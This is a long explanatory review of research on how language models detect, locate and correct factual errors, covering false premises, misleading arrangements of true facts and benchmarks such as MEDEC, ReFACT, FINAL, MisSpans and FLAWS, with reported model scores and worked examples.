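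An instruction to look for errors can also cause false alarms. *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), a newsletter article, describes a pilot from the same study in which Llama 3.1 8B challenged 74% of false premises but also 57% of sound questions. Its balanced accuracy was only 58.5%. The 74% almost matches o4-mini's score on the maths problems, but Li and colleagues don't report how often the instruction to check caused false alarms. Chen and colleagues' premises were all false too, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%.

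A correction can also be wrong. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gave models misinformation along with questions they had previously answered correctly. Telling the models to correct the misinformation raised the share of replies containing a correction from 2.25% to 51.50%, but most of those corrections were false. The share of replies with a false correction rose from 1.00% to 47.75%, while the share with an accurate one rose from 1.25% to 3.75%.

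### Corrections that readers miss

Even an accurate correction helps only if the reader notices it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined the wording of corrections in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers made 537 false statements in each language by filling in multiple-choice exam questions with wrong answers, then gave the statements to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

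Some prompts asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student preparing for an exam wanted search terms related to the statement, or a professor wanted academic papers on it. Unlike many of Chen and colleagues' requests, these prompts didn't discourage the model from commenting.

The models generally objected less often when the user wanted information than when the user asked whether the statement was true. The gap was smallest for two Qwen3.5 models. The models also objected less to a statement from a textbook than to one from a friend.

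Across all models and languages, 65.3% of the replies to students and professors contained some objection, counting indirect phrases such as "possibly an oversimplification" as well as plain statements that the claim was false. Most of the replies that objected in Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba did so only indirectly. In 29.4% of all replies to students and professors, the model both objected to the statement and praised or confirmed it, usually with the objection second. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained an objection.

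These figures may undercount corrections. The researchers counted only phrases that a lay reader could identify as an objection, because annotators had found it hard to recognise technical explanations that implicitly contradicted a statement.

The researchers recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese to find out what readers concluded from such replies. Each person saw five false statements with replies of one kind: plain refutation, indirect objection, praise or confirmation followed by indirect objection, or praise and confirmation alone. Participants believed they were judging search terms. They rated each statement's accuracy before and after reading the reply.

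Among English and German speakers, only plain refutation reliably made people more doubtful of the false statements. Even then, fewer than half of the final ratings called the statement inaccurate:

| Reply | English speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objection | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Plain refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

The objections in these replies appeared in the first fifth of the text, so their position can't fully explain why people missed them. The statements were also difficult ones that at least one model had failed to reject when asked directly. People looking for search terms may have had little reason to consider whether the statements were true.

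Among the Chinese speakers, by contrast, only praise or confirmation followed by an indirect objection significantly changed ratings in the right direction. The study had about 25 people per kind of reply in each language and used different statements for each language, so it is hard to know whether the difference reflects culture, education or chance.

The researchers also tried starting the model's reply with "Wait a minute", a simple remedy from *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026). This made models object to false statements more often, and for some models in English the rate matched that for direct questions. It also made models object to some true statements.

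### Requests and articles

These studies provide limited evidence about checking passages because a task request differs from a coherent article. Chen and colleagues surrounded each falsehood with details about the user and the format, not with true statements on the same subject. Their experiment therefore can't show whether such statements make a falsehood harder to detect.

The person making a request can also add information to it. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a maths problem that gives no prices. When the question added only that Jones was born in Ohio, a model answered that it couldn't calculate the total in dollars. When the question instead began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model used the invented price and answered $42. That is reasonable if the user is supplying a missing figure. But stating in an article that most of the Amazon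 lies in Peru doesn't make it true, and a checker has no reason to accept the claim.

The biggest difference is what the user wants from the model. In the LLM-Oasis and discharge-note tests, the models were told to look for errors, so reluctance to interrupt a task is unlikely to explain why they accepted so many. That reluctance is more relevant when someone asks a model to summarise, translate or answer questions about an article that contains an error.

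Patients' questions to chatbots resemble a credible passage with a false detail in it, because they often surround a false assumption with personal details. Zhu, Chen and colleagues report in *Cancer-Myth* that models often failed to recognise or address false assumptions in detailed questions about cancer. Sambara, Pu and colleagues explain in *MedRedFlag* that safe medical communication usually means addressing the misconception first, then responding to the patient's circumstances rather than to the original question.

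### Testing with and without a request for errors

A test of factual checking should therefore say whether it asked the system to look for errors, and it should ideally run both conditions. For the Peru claim, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Asked to look for errors | Asked for something else |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | Is it true that most of the Amazon rainforest lies in Peru? | Suggest some reading on why most of the Amazon rainforest lies in Peru. |
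| Whole passage | Does this passage contain a factual error? | Summarise this passage in one sentence. |

LLM-Oasis compares single claims with passages when the model is asked to look for errors. *Pushback in a Haystack* uses single claims and compares requests to look for errors with requests to do another task. Chen and colleagues measure the effect of adding instructions to requests of the second kind. None of these studies tests both kinds of request on both single claims and passages, using the same claims and models throughout. Such a test would show whether placing an error in a passage makes it harder for the model to detect, makes the model less likely to report it, or both.

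Each combination also needs a true version, with Brazil in place of Peru, to measure false alarms. The exact instruction can also change how confident a model needs to be before it reports an error. The proofreading prompt in *CLFEC* (2026), a test using Chinese professional writing, tells models not to correct anything they can't confidently identify as wrong. That should reduce false alarms but may also lower sensitivity.

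Scoring should record whether a model objects to a falsehood separately from whether it answers correctly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that a chatbot can ignore a false premise and still answer correctly, which gives the user accurate information but no warning about the premise. Scoring also needs a clear rule for replies that only partly object. In *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), which tested models on questions about images, two automated judges sometimes disagreed about replies that mentioned a mismatch but answered the question anyway.

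A high score on direct questions can overstate how many errors users will learn about. Suppose a model detects 90% of errors when asked, mentions two-thirds of those when it is doing another task, and readers notice half of the mentions. Readers would then learn about only 30% of the errors.

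## Accurate statements that add up to a false account

In most of the failures so far, a passage contained a false claim, and the checker lost it, misjudged it or didn't report it. The fifth premise is that a passage is accurate if every claim in it is true. This holds for the Amazon passage because it is a list of facts that would mean much the same in any order. But a story or an argument also conveys how its facts are connected, and those connections can be wrong even when each fact is true.

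### Stated, implied or only invited

A passage states a false claim if its words can't be true unless the claim is. It implies the claim if the words could be true without it, but an ordinary reader will take the writer to mean it. It merely invites the claim if readers may jump to that conclusion by themselves. One test is to add a denial of the claim to the passage. The denial would contradict a statement, surprise the reader after an implication, and cause little surprise after an invitation.

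| Problem | Passage | What really happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | The council closed the bridge. A lorry fell into the river. | The lorry fell first, and the council closed the bridge because of it. | Implies a false order |
| Suggested cause | Ana started new tablets on Monday. She had a rash on Tuesday. | She had walked through nettles. | Invites a false cause |
| Omitted qualification | The drug halved deaths in a large trial. Doctors can prescribe it to adults of any age. | Everyone in the trial was under 40. | Implies that the result covers older patients |
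| Shared name | Mary Cole trained as a surgeon. She won the national chess title in 1988. | The surgeon and the chess champion are different people. | States a falsehood about the surgeon |

Small changes can move a passage from one category to another. "Then a lorry fell into the river" would state the false order. The sentences about Ana would imply the false cause if they appeared in an article about the tablets' side effects, because there would be no other reason to mention her rash.

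If "Mary Cole" replaced "She", the passage would imply the last falsehood instead of stating it. An extractor makes this replacement so that the claim can stand alone, and a search then confirms that a Mary Cole won the title. The shared-name passage is not a true exception to the fifth premise, because one of its claims was false until the extractor reworded it.

*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) shows that even a single sentence can mislead in this way. Told that John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her, readers will assume that the fight came first and often that it prompted the decision. Both halves are still true if John had decided beforehand. Formal logic doesn't help, because a valid deduction can mislead too. "Tariffs will rise for France or some other European countries"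 follows from "Tariffs will rise for France", but it suggests that other countries may be affected.

### Two people in one biography

Language models sometimes merge people who share a name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, gave models search results for each name, and asked for a biography. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The Dick Hanley born in 1936 was a swimmer, but the one who died in 1970 was a different man, known for American football. FActScore gives this biography 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it.

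Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person. It matches each group to a single Wikipedia page and checks the facts against that page only. Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
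| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama looks more accurate than Tulu on the first measure and less accurate on the second. An automatic version of D-FActScore showed only about half of Llama's drop. These models date from 2023, and the researchers chose names likely to cause the error, so the figures don't show how common it is today.

### True statements in a false order

Unlike the facts in a merged biography, which can be traced to two Wikipedia pages, rearranged events may all come from the same source. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark of such rearrangements called MontageLie. Its deceptive accounts arrange statements that are true to a source so that they tell a different story, without adding invented facts. An evaluator should score these accounts lower than faithful ones.

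The benchmark measures this with AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen faithful account above a randomly chosen deceptive one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% on both AUC and balanced accuracy, but the two measures aren't otherwise interchangeable.

False passages in MontageLie are wrong only in how their statements are arranged, and splitting a passage into single claims discards that arrangement. FActScore, which splits passages this way, averaged 50.45%, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o-mini, reading whole texts, averaged 64.23%, and no existing evaluator of either kind reached 65%.

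The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, DoveScore, keeps the separate facts but also checks the order of events. Suppose a source about a charity in Leeds reports three events in this order:

1. Auditors discover that money is missing.
2. The treasurer resigns.
3. The charity loses its main grant.

A deceptive account might read:

> The treasurer of a Leeds charity resigned. Auditors discovered that money was missing. The charity lost its main grant.

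In the source, the treasurer resigns after the discovery and looks like a suspect, but in the deceptive account, the treasurer seems to have left before any sign of trouble.

DoveScore first separates descriptive facts from events. That the charity is in Leeds is a descriptive fact, with no place in the sequence, and the other three statements are events. DoveScore then checks all four against the source, and all four pass. FActScore would stop there and award 100%. DoveScore goes on to compare the order of the events:

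| Pair of events | First in the source | First in the account | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and resignation | Discovery | Resignation | No |
| Discovery and loss of grant | Discovery | Discovery | Yes |
| Resignation and loss of grant | Resignation | Resignation | Yes |

The mismatch should lower the score by an amount that depends on the formula. If the formula counted correctly ordered pairs, the account would get two out of three for order. Averaging that with its perfect score for facts would give 83%, which sounds fairly reliable even though the one reversed pair is what clears the treasurer.

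DoveScore averaged 65.25% on MontageLie. Zheng and colleagues report that it beat existing text-splitting methods by over 8%, but it beat GPT-4o-mini reading whole texts by only about one point. On the benchmark's "extreme" cases it scored 57.87%, slightly below the best existing evaluator's 59.24%. Checking order clearly improves on checking isolated facts, but these results give little evidence that it improves on reading the whole text. Newer models may also read whole texts better than GPT-4o-mini does.

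Comparing sequences also misses some errors. It would reveal nothing wrong with Ana's story, whose events are in the right order, or with the drug-trial passage, which has no misplaced event. A checker has to work out when events happened, not just when the text mentions them. "The charity lost its grant. A month earlier, auditors had discovered that money was missing" is accurate although it mentions the later event first. The comparison needs a source that covers the same events, so someone checking a news story against the open web would have to establish the true sequence first.

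### Losing the caveats

A passage can also mislead by leaving something out. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, studied which facts survive when language models discuss a question. They had GPT-5 break 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into short facts. They then gave different facts to different models and had the models discuss a yes-or-no question for three rounds.

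In one dilemma, a woman plans to say nothing more about her boyfriend's expired passport and to go on holiday without him if he doesn't renew it in time. She has already reminded him several times. A reader who knows about the plan but not the reminders has learned only true things, but will probably judge her more harshly.

After each round, the researchers listed the facts that still appeared in at least one model's output. They used GPT-5 to judge whether those facts alone would significantly mislead a reader about the original events.

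| After round | Misleading, moral dilemmas | Misleading, news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 49.3% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 58.4% |

The surviving facts came from the original text, so a checker that compared each one with that text should accept them all. They also tended to be more general than those that disappeared. When the researchers kept only the facts that every model still mentioned, about 90% or more of the lists were misleading from the first round onwards. But the models had started with different facts and had few in common, and such a short list is unlikely to give a fair picture.

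The evidence about caveats is indirect. Lists that had lost more facts were more likely to mislead, but the correlation was modest (−0.26 for the dilemmas and −0.31 for news). Wan and colleagues infer that it also matters which facts are lost, and suggest that caveats, conditions and counterevidence matter most. But they didn't compare kinds of fact, and their human annotators checked other parts of the study, not GPT-5's judgments about what was misleading. A more direct test would be to remove a caveat from one copy of a list and an incidental detail from another, then ask people what they conclude from each.

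### Would a complete list of claims be enough?

A defender of the fifth premise can reply that the lists in these examples are incomplete. If a passage says that one thing happened because of another, the "because" is also a claim and belongs on the list.

When a passage states a connection between two facts, a checker can test that connection as a separate claim. *LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that Mars rotates more slowly than Earth because it has less mass. Mars does have less mass and does rotate more slowly, but the mass isn't the reason. Listing the causal claim alongside the other two would expose the error, but existing checkers often leave it out. In a small test with 50 samples from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Factcheck-GPT overlooked 48% of the logical connections, SAFE 60% and VeriScore 78%.

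The checker that Xie and colleagues built identifies the main connection in each sentence, which may be cause, condition, time or concession. It then searches for evidence about that connection and has five language models vote on whether it holds. Other researchers have tried to preserve connections during extraction. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* has a model list relationships such as cause, time, comparison and attribution before splitting a claim, and *VeriFact* (2025) is also designed to keep relational information that ordinary extraction loses.

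Each connection needs its own evidence, because proving that two events happened doesn't prove that one caused the other. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) proposes rules for combining causal evidence. If the claim is that A causes B, but the evidence shows that A causes C and C prevents B, the rules treat the claim as contradicted. This can give the wrong result when A affects B in two ways. Exercise makes people hungry, and hunger can lead to weight gain, but exercise can still cause weight loss.

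A checker that works through sentences separately would also miss the false order in the bridge and charity passages, where the connection lies between sentences. Including every possible connection would make the list very long. Eight events form 28 pairs, and 35 events form 595. Suppose a checker clears 99% of true items and its errors are independent:

| Claims in an accurate passage | Passages cleared, claims only | Passages cleared, claims and all pairs |
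|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 70% |
| 35 | 70% | 0.2% |

Repairing the fifth premise this way makes the second much harder to satisfy. Recording only the order of the 35 events takes 34 entries, each linking two neighbouring events. Recording causes takes more, because an event's cause may lie anywhere in the story.

A more practical list would include only the connections that readers are likely to infer. Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model write out those inferences, which they call claim expansion, and scoring the original claim by the share of them that can be verified. They acknowledge that the model may invent inferences that are irrelevant or reflect social prejudice. They also propose verifying the inferences with formal logic, but this would lower the scores of some harmless sentences. For example, people who read that the US Federal Reserve may raise interest rates reasonably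 infer that it may not, but that doesn't follow logically. Chan and colleagues raise this objection to a different proposal, but it applies to theirs too.

Checkers also need to do more than predict what readers will infer. *RCMN* (2026) found that models could often recover a message's likely interpretation but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when the problem was missing information. Even a plainly stated claim can be hard to specify completely. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity*, point out that "unemployment is falling" doesn't state which period or data revision it refers to, and that there is no accepted formal way to specify them.

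A complete list of claims to check becomes unworkable once it has to cover omissions. The list for the drug-trial passage would need an entry such as "Nothing left out of this passage would change what a reader concludes from it." No search could settle that claim, because the relevant evidence is everything else known about the drug.

The problem is easier to handle when a fuller account is available for comparison. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines news previews that are accurate but mislead because they omit something in the full article, and *Latent Causal Void* (2026) tries to reconstruct the missing fact from other coverage. Someone still has to decide which missing facts matter, since every article leaves things out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identified eight types of omission in news and found that one type, simplifying a complex issue, was more common in real news than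 in misinformation.

Adding "This passage is not misleading" to every list would make the premise true, but checking that entry would mean evaluating the whole passage, which the list was supposed to make easier. Without that entry, the premise still holds if the only question is whether a passage states a falsehood and the list includes every connection the passage states. The premise can fail if the question is whether readers will come away with a false belief, because a passage can mislead them even when every entry on the list is true.

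## Knowing that a passage is wrong and finding where

A checker can label the Peru passage false for the wrong reason. Suppose it objects to the first sentence on the grounds that the rainforest covers less than half of the Amazon basin. The first sentence is true, and the checker has missed the falsehood about Peru. A test that records only a yes-or-no label still gives the checker full credit, because "false" is the correct label for the passage.

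Detection means deciding that a passage contains an error. Localisation means identifying which sentence or words are false, and correction means replacing them with something true. A checker can succeed at one and fail at the next:

| Checker's answer on the Peru passage | Detection | Localisation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage is accurate. | Wrong | – | – |
| False: the forest covers less than half of the basin. | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
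| False: most of the forest lies in Colombia, not Peru. | Right | Right | Wrong |
| False: most of the forest lies in Brazil, not Peru. | Right | Right | Right |

A test with paired passages, such as LLM-Oasis, limits how much a checker gains from lucky verdicts. A checker that always disputes the size of the forest will also reject the true version of the passage, so it scores 50% on the pair. But the score can't show which of its correct verdicts were lucky.

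A checker also raises more mistaken objections as passages get longer. The checker in the earlier example is right about 93.3% of single claims. In a passage with 35 claims, one of them false, it flags on average 0.93 false claims and 34 × 0.067 = 2.3 true ones, so an editor who followed up every objection would find only about 29% of them right. In a passage with eight claims, one of them false, the figure is 67%.

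### Scoring a location

The simplest test of localisation is to number the sentences and ask which one is wrong. This is easy to score but crude. The second sentence of the Peru passage also says that the forest extends into nine countries, so a checker that wrongly disputed that number would still choose the right sentence.

A stricter test asks the checker to mark the false words and compares them with the words that annotators marked. The usual measure is intersection over union: the number of words that both marked, divided by the number that either marked. Suppose the annotators marked "most of it lies in Peru":

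| Words the checker marks | Marked by both | Marked by either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| most of it lies in Peru | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| lies in Peru | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| Peru | 1 | 6 | 17% |
| The whole second sentence | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| extends into nine countries | 0 | 10 | 0% |

If the pass mark is 50%, an answer that marks the whole sentence passes and one that marks only "Peru" fails, although "Peru" is the only word an editor needs to change.

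A third method lets the checker describe each error in its own words, such as "The passage puts most of the forest in Peru, but most of it is in Brazil." A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the description matches an error on the annotators' list. Descriptions can cover errors that no single phrase contains, such as events in the wrong order, but the score depends on the judge.

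When a text can contain several errors, researchers usually report precision and recall. Precision is the share of the checker's objections that are right. Recall is the share of the errors that it finds, which is sensitivity counted error by error. Suppose a set of texts contains 10 errors and a checker reports 8, of which 6 are real. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. F1 combines the two:

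F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67.

Specificity has no obvious equivalent here, because a text has no fixed number of places where a checker could rightly stay silent.

### Clinical notes with one error

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could detect, locate and correct errors in clinical notes that each contained one error or none. The test set has 925 notes, 475 of them with an error. About two-thirds of the notes came from medical exam questions, and annotators created errors in these by writing a wrong answer into the patient's story. The rest were real notes from three hospital systems, in which medical students planted the errors. The model received each note as numbered sentences and had to either reply that the note was correct or give the number of the wrong sentence and a corrected version.

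In one note, a 23-year-old man collapses while pitching in a baseball game. The note gives his diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and the next sentence reports no audible murmurs. The correct diagnosis was hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, detected that the diagnosis conflicted with the lack of a murmur, which aortic stenosis normally causes. But it marked the sentence about murmurs as the error and changed this true finding to say that the patient had a murmur.

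A contradiction shows that at least one of two statements is false, but not which one. If the Peru passage also gave Brazil's figure of 60%, a reader would still need to know something about the Amazon to decide which country's figure to correct.

Other models flagged notes for reasons unrelated to the error. One note describes a woman with weakness, heartburn and mild anaemia, and the planted error is the next step in her care, which should have been a referral for an endoscopy. Several models and a doctor who took the same test correctly said that the note contained an error, but they proposed other corrections. OpenAI's o1-preview and several other OpenAI models deleted vitamin B12 from the supplements she had already taken. GPT-4, with one of the two prompts, lowered her pulse from 120 to 100. The doctor wanted to check her for HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer.

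Two doctors judged 569 of the notes between them. The table shows how often they and two of the models gave the right verdict and picked the right sentence. Calling a correct note correct counts as right in both columns.

| | Right verdict | Right sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 65.6% |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 61.4% |

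Doctor 1 was clearly best at detection but no better than Claude at localisation. Most of the drop came on the hospital notes, where Doctor 1 scored 76.0% for detection and 41.8% for localisation. The students had to make each error in those notes contradict at least two other parts of the note, which may have made errors easy to notice but harder to pinpoint. Doctor 2 scored 71.3% on the same kind of note, so the task was possible. But on the 242 notes that both doctors judged, they agreed on the verdict only 69.0% of the time and on the sentence 57.9% of the time.

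In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with nine models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-5. Their best method added ten similar notes from the training set, with the answers, to each prompt. With these examples, GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 74.1% of notes, up from 67.6% without them, and chose the right sentence on 69.8%, up from 60.1%. That made it slightly better than either doctor at choosing the sentence, though the doctors had no such examples and judged only some of the notes.

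The overall scores don't show how differently the models behave on notes with and without errors. The rates below follow from the published results for each type of error. The last column is the share of a model's flags that pointed to a wrong sentence.

| Model | Notes with an error, flagged | Notes with an error, right sentence | Correct notes, unflagged | Flags that found the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
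| o1-preview | 95.2% | 83.4% | 38.2% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% | 53.7% | 78.2% | 65% |
| GPT-5, with examples | 94.9% | 86.7% | 52.0% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1, with examples | 67.2% | 62.3% | 78.9% | 71% |

GPT-5 flagged almost half of the correct notes, which makes its results on the notes with errors less impressive than they look. More than a third of its flags would have sent a doctor to a sentence with nothing wrong in it, usually in a correct note. When a note did contain an error, GPT-5 usually chose the right sentence. So did o1-preview, even though it flagged 62% of correct notes. Real errors apparently tend to stand out from the things these models flag needlessly.

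Deciding whether a passage contains an error can be harder than finding where it is. Ahmed and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 on only the notes with errors, so that it no longer had to decide whether there was one. It then chose the right sentence in 79% of them, up from 62%. They describe this experiment only briefly, but presumably the model could no longer answer that a note was correct. If so, GPT-4.1 could often find the wrong sentence in notes it would otherwise have called correct.

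The models had particular trouble with errors that depended on several sentences, such as a treatment plan that ignored earlier blood-pressure readings. GPT-4.1 found 54% of the errors in managing a patient's care, compared with 78% of those in treatment. Ahmed and colleagues count 143 of GPT-4.1's 274 mistakes as "near misses", which they describe as choosing a sentence beside the error. Their other figures contradict this, because GPT-4.1 flagged a note correctly but chose the wrong sentence in only 23 cases, so most of the 143 must be something else. The murmur example shows that near misses happen, but it doesn't establish how often.

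Correction is harder to measure, because one mistake can have several good corrections. MEDEC scores a correction by its similarity to a reference sentence. In a note about a boy with an immune disorder, the reference answer was Bruton agammaglobulinemia, and several models wrote "X-linked agammaglobulinemia", another name for the same disease. Doctor 1 scored 0.45 out of 1 for corrections, below GPT-4o-mini's 0.53, partly because the doctor's answers were longer. The score evidently depends on matching the expected wording as well as on medical accuracy. Telling GPT-4.1 which sentence was wrong raised its correction score only from 0.67 to 0.72, so finding the error wasn't its only difficulty.

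OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all these models, so the scores may not reflect what their current models can do. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, includes MEDEC's exam-based notes and tests models as recent as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 ranked first on the group of open-ended tests that contains MEDEC. But that ranking also covers tasks such as answering patients' questions, so it is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.2 locates errors.

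### False words in scientific answers

It is easier to identify the sentence that contains an error than the exact words that are wrong. For *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) took popular answers from Reddit's science forum r/AskScience and had a language model falsify them by either negating a statement or replacing a term, such as changing "your DNA" to "your RNA". Human annotators kept only the results that were coherent and false, which left 1,001 pairs of true and false answers. As in the exam-based part of MEDEC, a checker usually has to know the subject, because the answer comes with no source to compare it with.

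The models had to say whether an answer was false, mark the error in a false answer, and supply the right term when the wrong one was already marked. For negations, the target was a whole sentence. A marked passage counted as correct if it overlapped the target by at least 50%.

| Model | Verdict | Negated sentence located | Replaced term located | Term corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 66% | 47% | 28% |
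| Gemma-3-27B | 71% | 61% | 46% | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 69% | 13% | – |

(The study gives two different sets of correction scores for the open-weights models, so only GPT-4o's appears here.)

The columns in GPT-4o's row have different baselines, so the scores shouldn't be read as a steady decline from detection to correction. Guessing gives 50% on the verdict but very little on finding a short phrase in an answer of about 130 words. GPT-4o's 67% on verdicts is only 17 points above chance, while its 47% on replaced terms took real knowledge. The localisation test also used only false answers, so the model didn't have to decide whether anything was wrong. For corrections, the model had to produce the exact original term, and a suitable synonym would fail.

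Wang and colleagues also showed the models the true and false answers side by side. The two versions differ only where the error is, so a model can locate it by comparing them and only has to decide which version is right. GPT-4o chose correctly 60% of the time. Apparently it often didn't know which statement was true, or didn't use what it knew, and locating the error was not its main problem in these cases.

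Of the models' 5,826 wrong selections, 90.6% had no characters in common with the error, and about 61% were unrelated to it in meaning. Many were technical terms, names or generic scientific phrases. Wang and colleagues conclude that models select prominent words instead of checking facts, and note that the pattern was nearly as strong in a model with 70 billion parameters as in one with a billion.

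Guessing is a simpler explanation for at least some of this. Every answer in the localisation test contained an error and the model had to mark something, so a model that didn't know which term was false could only guess. Scientific answers are full of technical terms, so a guess will often land on one. To separate the two explanations, one could first ask the model about each falsified fact directly, then count only the errors it had the knowledge to find.

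### Comparing a text with its source

A checker that has the source should need much less knowledge. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) presents FINAL, a benchmark of 1,405 summaries with their source texts. The summaries contain 2,131 errors, which the researchers described in plain language. An error is anything in the summary that the source doesn't support, even if it is true.

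Listing the errors was difficult. The summaries came from an older collection in which annotators had already explained what was wrong. When the researchers used a language model to suggest further errors and checked its suggestions by hand, the total rose by 31%. Of 500 summaries that the older collection labelled consistent, 128 contained errors, so a checker that found those errors would have been marked wrong under the older labels.

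Four models, all from 2024, listed the errors they found, and GPT-4o matched their lists against the researchers' descriptions. On a sample that people had also matched, 95% of GPT-4o's matches were right, and it found 92% of the true matches. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a precision of 66%, a recall of 67% and an F1 of 0.67. The four models averaged an F1 of 0.60 when they reasoned freely and 0.55 when they first split the summary into single facts, as FActScore does.

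In one experiment, FINAL separated localisation from detection by using the true labels to remove every error-free summary, which gave the models perfect detection. Claude's precision rose to 75%, but its recall stayed at 67% and its F1 reached only 0.71. Most of its difficulty was therefore in finding the errors within a summary, not in deciding which summaries had any.

In another experiment, the models either answered a yes-or-no question about each summary or listed its errors, with any non-empty list counting as "inconsistent". Listing errors produced better verdicts, as measured by F1. When asked the direct question, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed many more faulty summaries. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that having to list every error encourages a more thorough reading. They may be right, but the comparison favours the lists in two ways. First, a faulty summary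 counts as correctly detected even if every error on the model's list is imaginary. Second, about 80% of the summaries are faulty, so objecting more readily is usually rewarded.

Outside knowledge can make a model worse at this kind of checking. For example, a source might say only that the Amazon rainforest extends into nine countries, while the summary adds that Peru is one of them. The addition is true, but the source doesn't support it, so FINAL counts it as an error. Such additions were the most common errors the models missed. The researchers took some of the true additions that GPT-4o had missed and made them false, for instance by moving a protest to a different British city. GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false versions. It had probably missed the originals because they agreed with its outside knowledge, although its task was to compare the two texts.

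The false alarms had other causes. The models often flagged statements that the source implied but did not make outright. They also flagged summaries for leaving out details, although their instructions were to check only what the summary included.

### True and false words in one sentence

*MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) locates false details at the level of words within a sentence. It pairs 280 fake news stories with real ones on the same subjects. Two language experts marked the shortest phrases in each fake story that departed from the real one, which was their only reference. In one pair, the fake story calls the Pizzagate conspiracy theory a "controversy" and the real one calls it a "hoax", so a single word is false and the rest of the sentence may be accurate.

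None of the 15 models did well. The table shows F1 scores for three of them, prompted without an example, first when the marked words had to match exactly and then when any overlap was enough. The last row compares the two experts' choices with each other.

| | Exact match | Any overlap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
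| The two experts | 0.70–0.76 | 0.85 |

The experts' scores are a realistic upper limit, and they show that much of the difficulty is deciding where a false phrase begins and ends. The models tended to mark one long phrase where the experts had marked several short ones, and they often missed some of the errors in sentences that had more than one. But even when any overlap counted as a match, the models' scores were only about half the level of the experts' agreement with each other.

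Some of the remaining gap comes from what MisSpans counts as false. The experts marked anything that the real story didn't mention, along with spelling and grammatical mistakes. DeepSeek's model often noted the spelling mistakes but didn't count them as misinformation, which is reasonable. A low score can therefore mean that a model missed an error or that it applied a different definition of error. All the stories were fake, so there is no yes-or-no score to compare with these figures.

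### Errors in whole papers

A scientific paper gives a checker far more places to look. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserted errors into papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 listed a paper's main claims, then rewrote one or more passages to undermine one of those claims. The prompt required a conceptual flaw that an expert could find from the paper alone. The checker therefore needs no outside source, but it must understand the argument, and the evidence may be many pages from the altered passage.

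The researchers discarded errors that were too easy, including any that the model could find again after writing them. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors remained. The finished benchmark has 713 altered papers. A checker could submit up to ten passages from each paper, with the most suspicious first, and succeeded if any matched a passage affected by the error. A length limit stopped it from submitting the whole paper.

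| Model | Error among first 3 passages | Error among first 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

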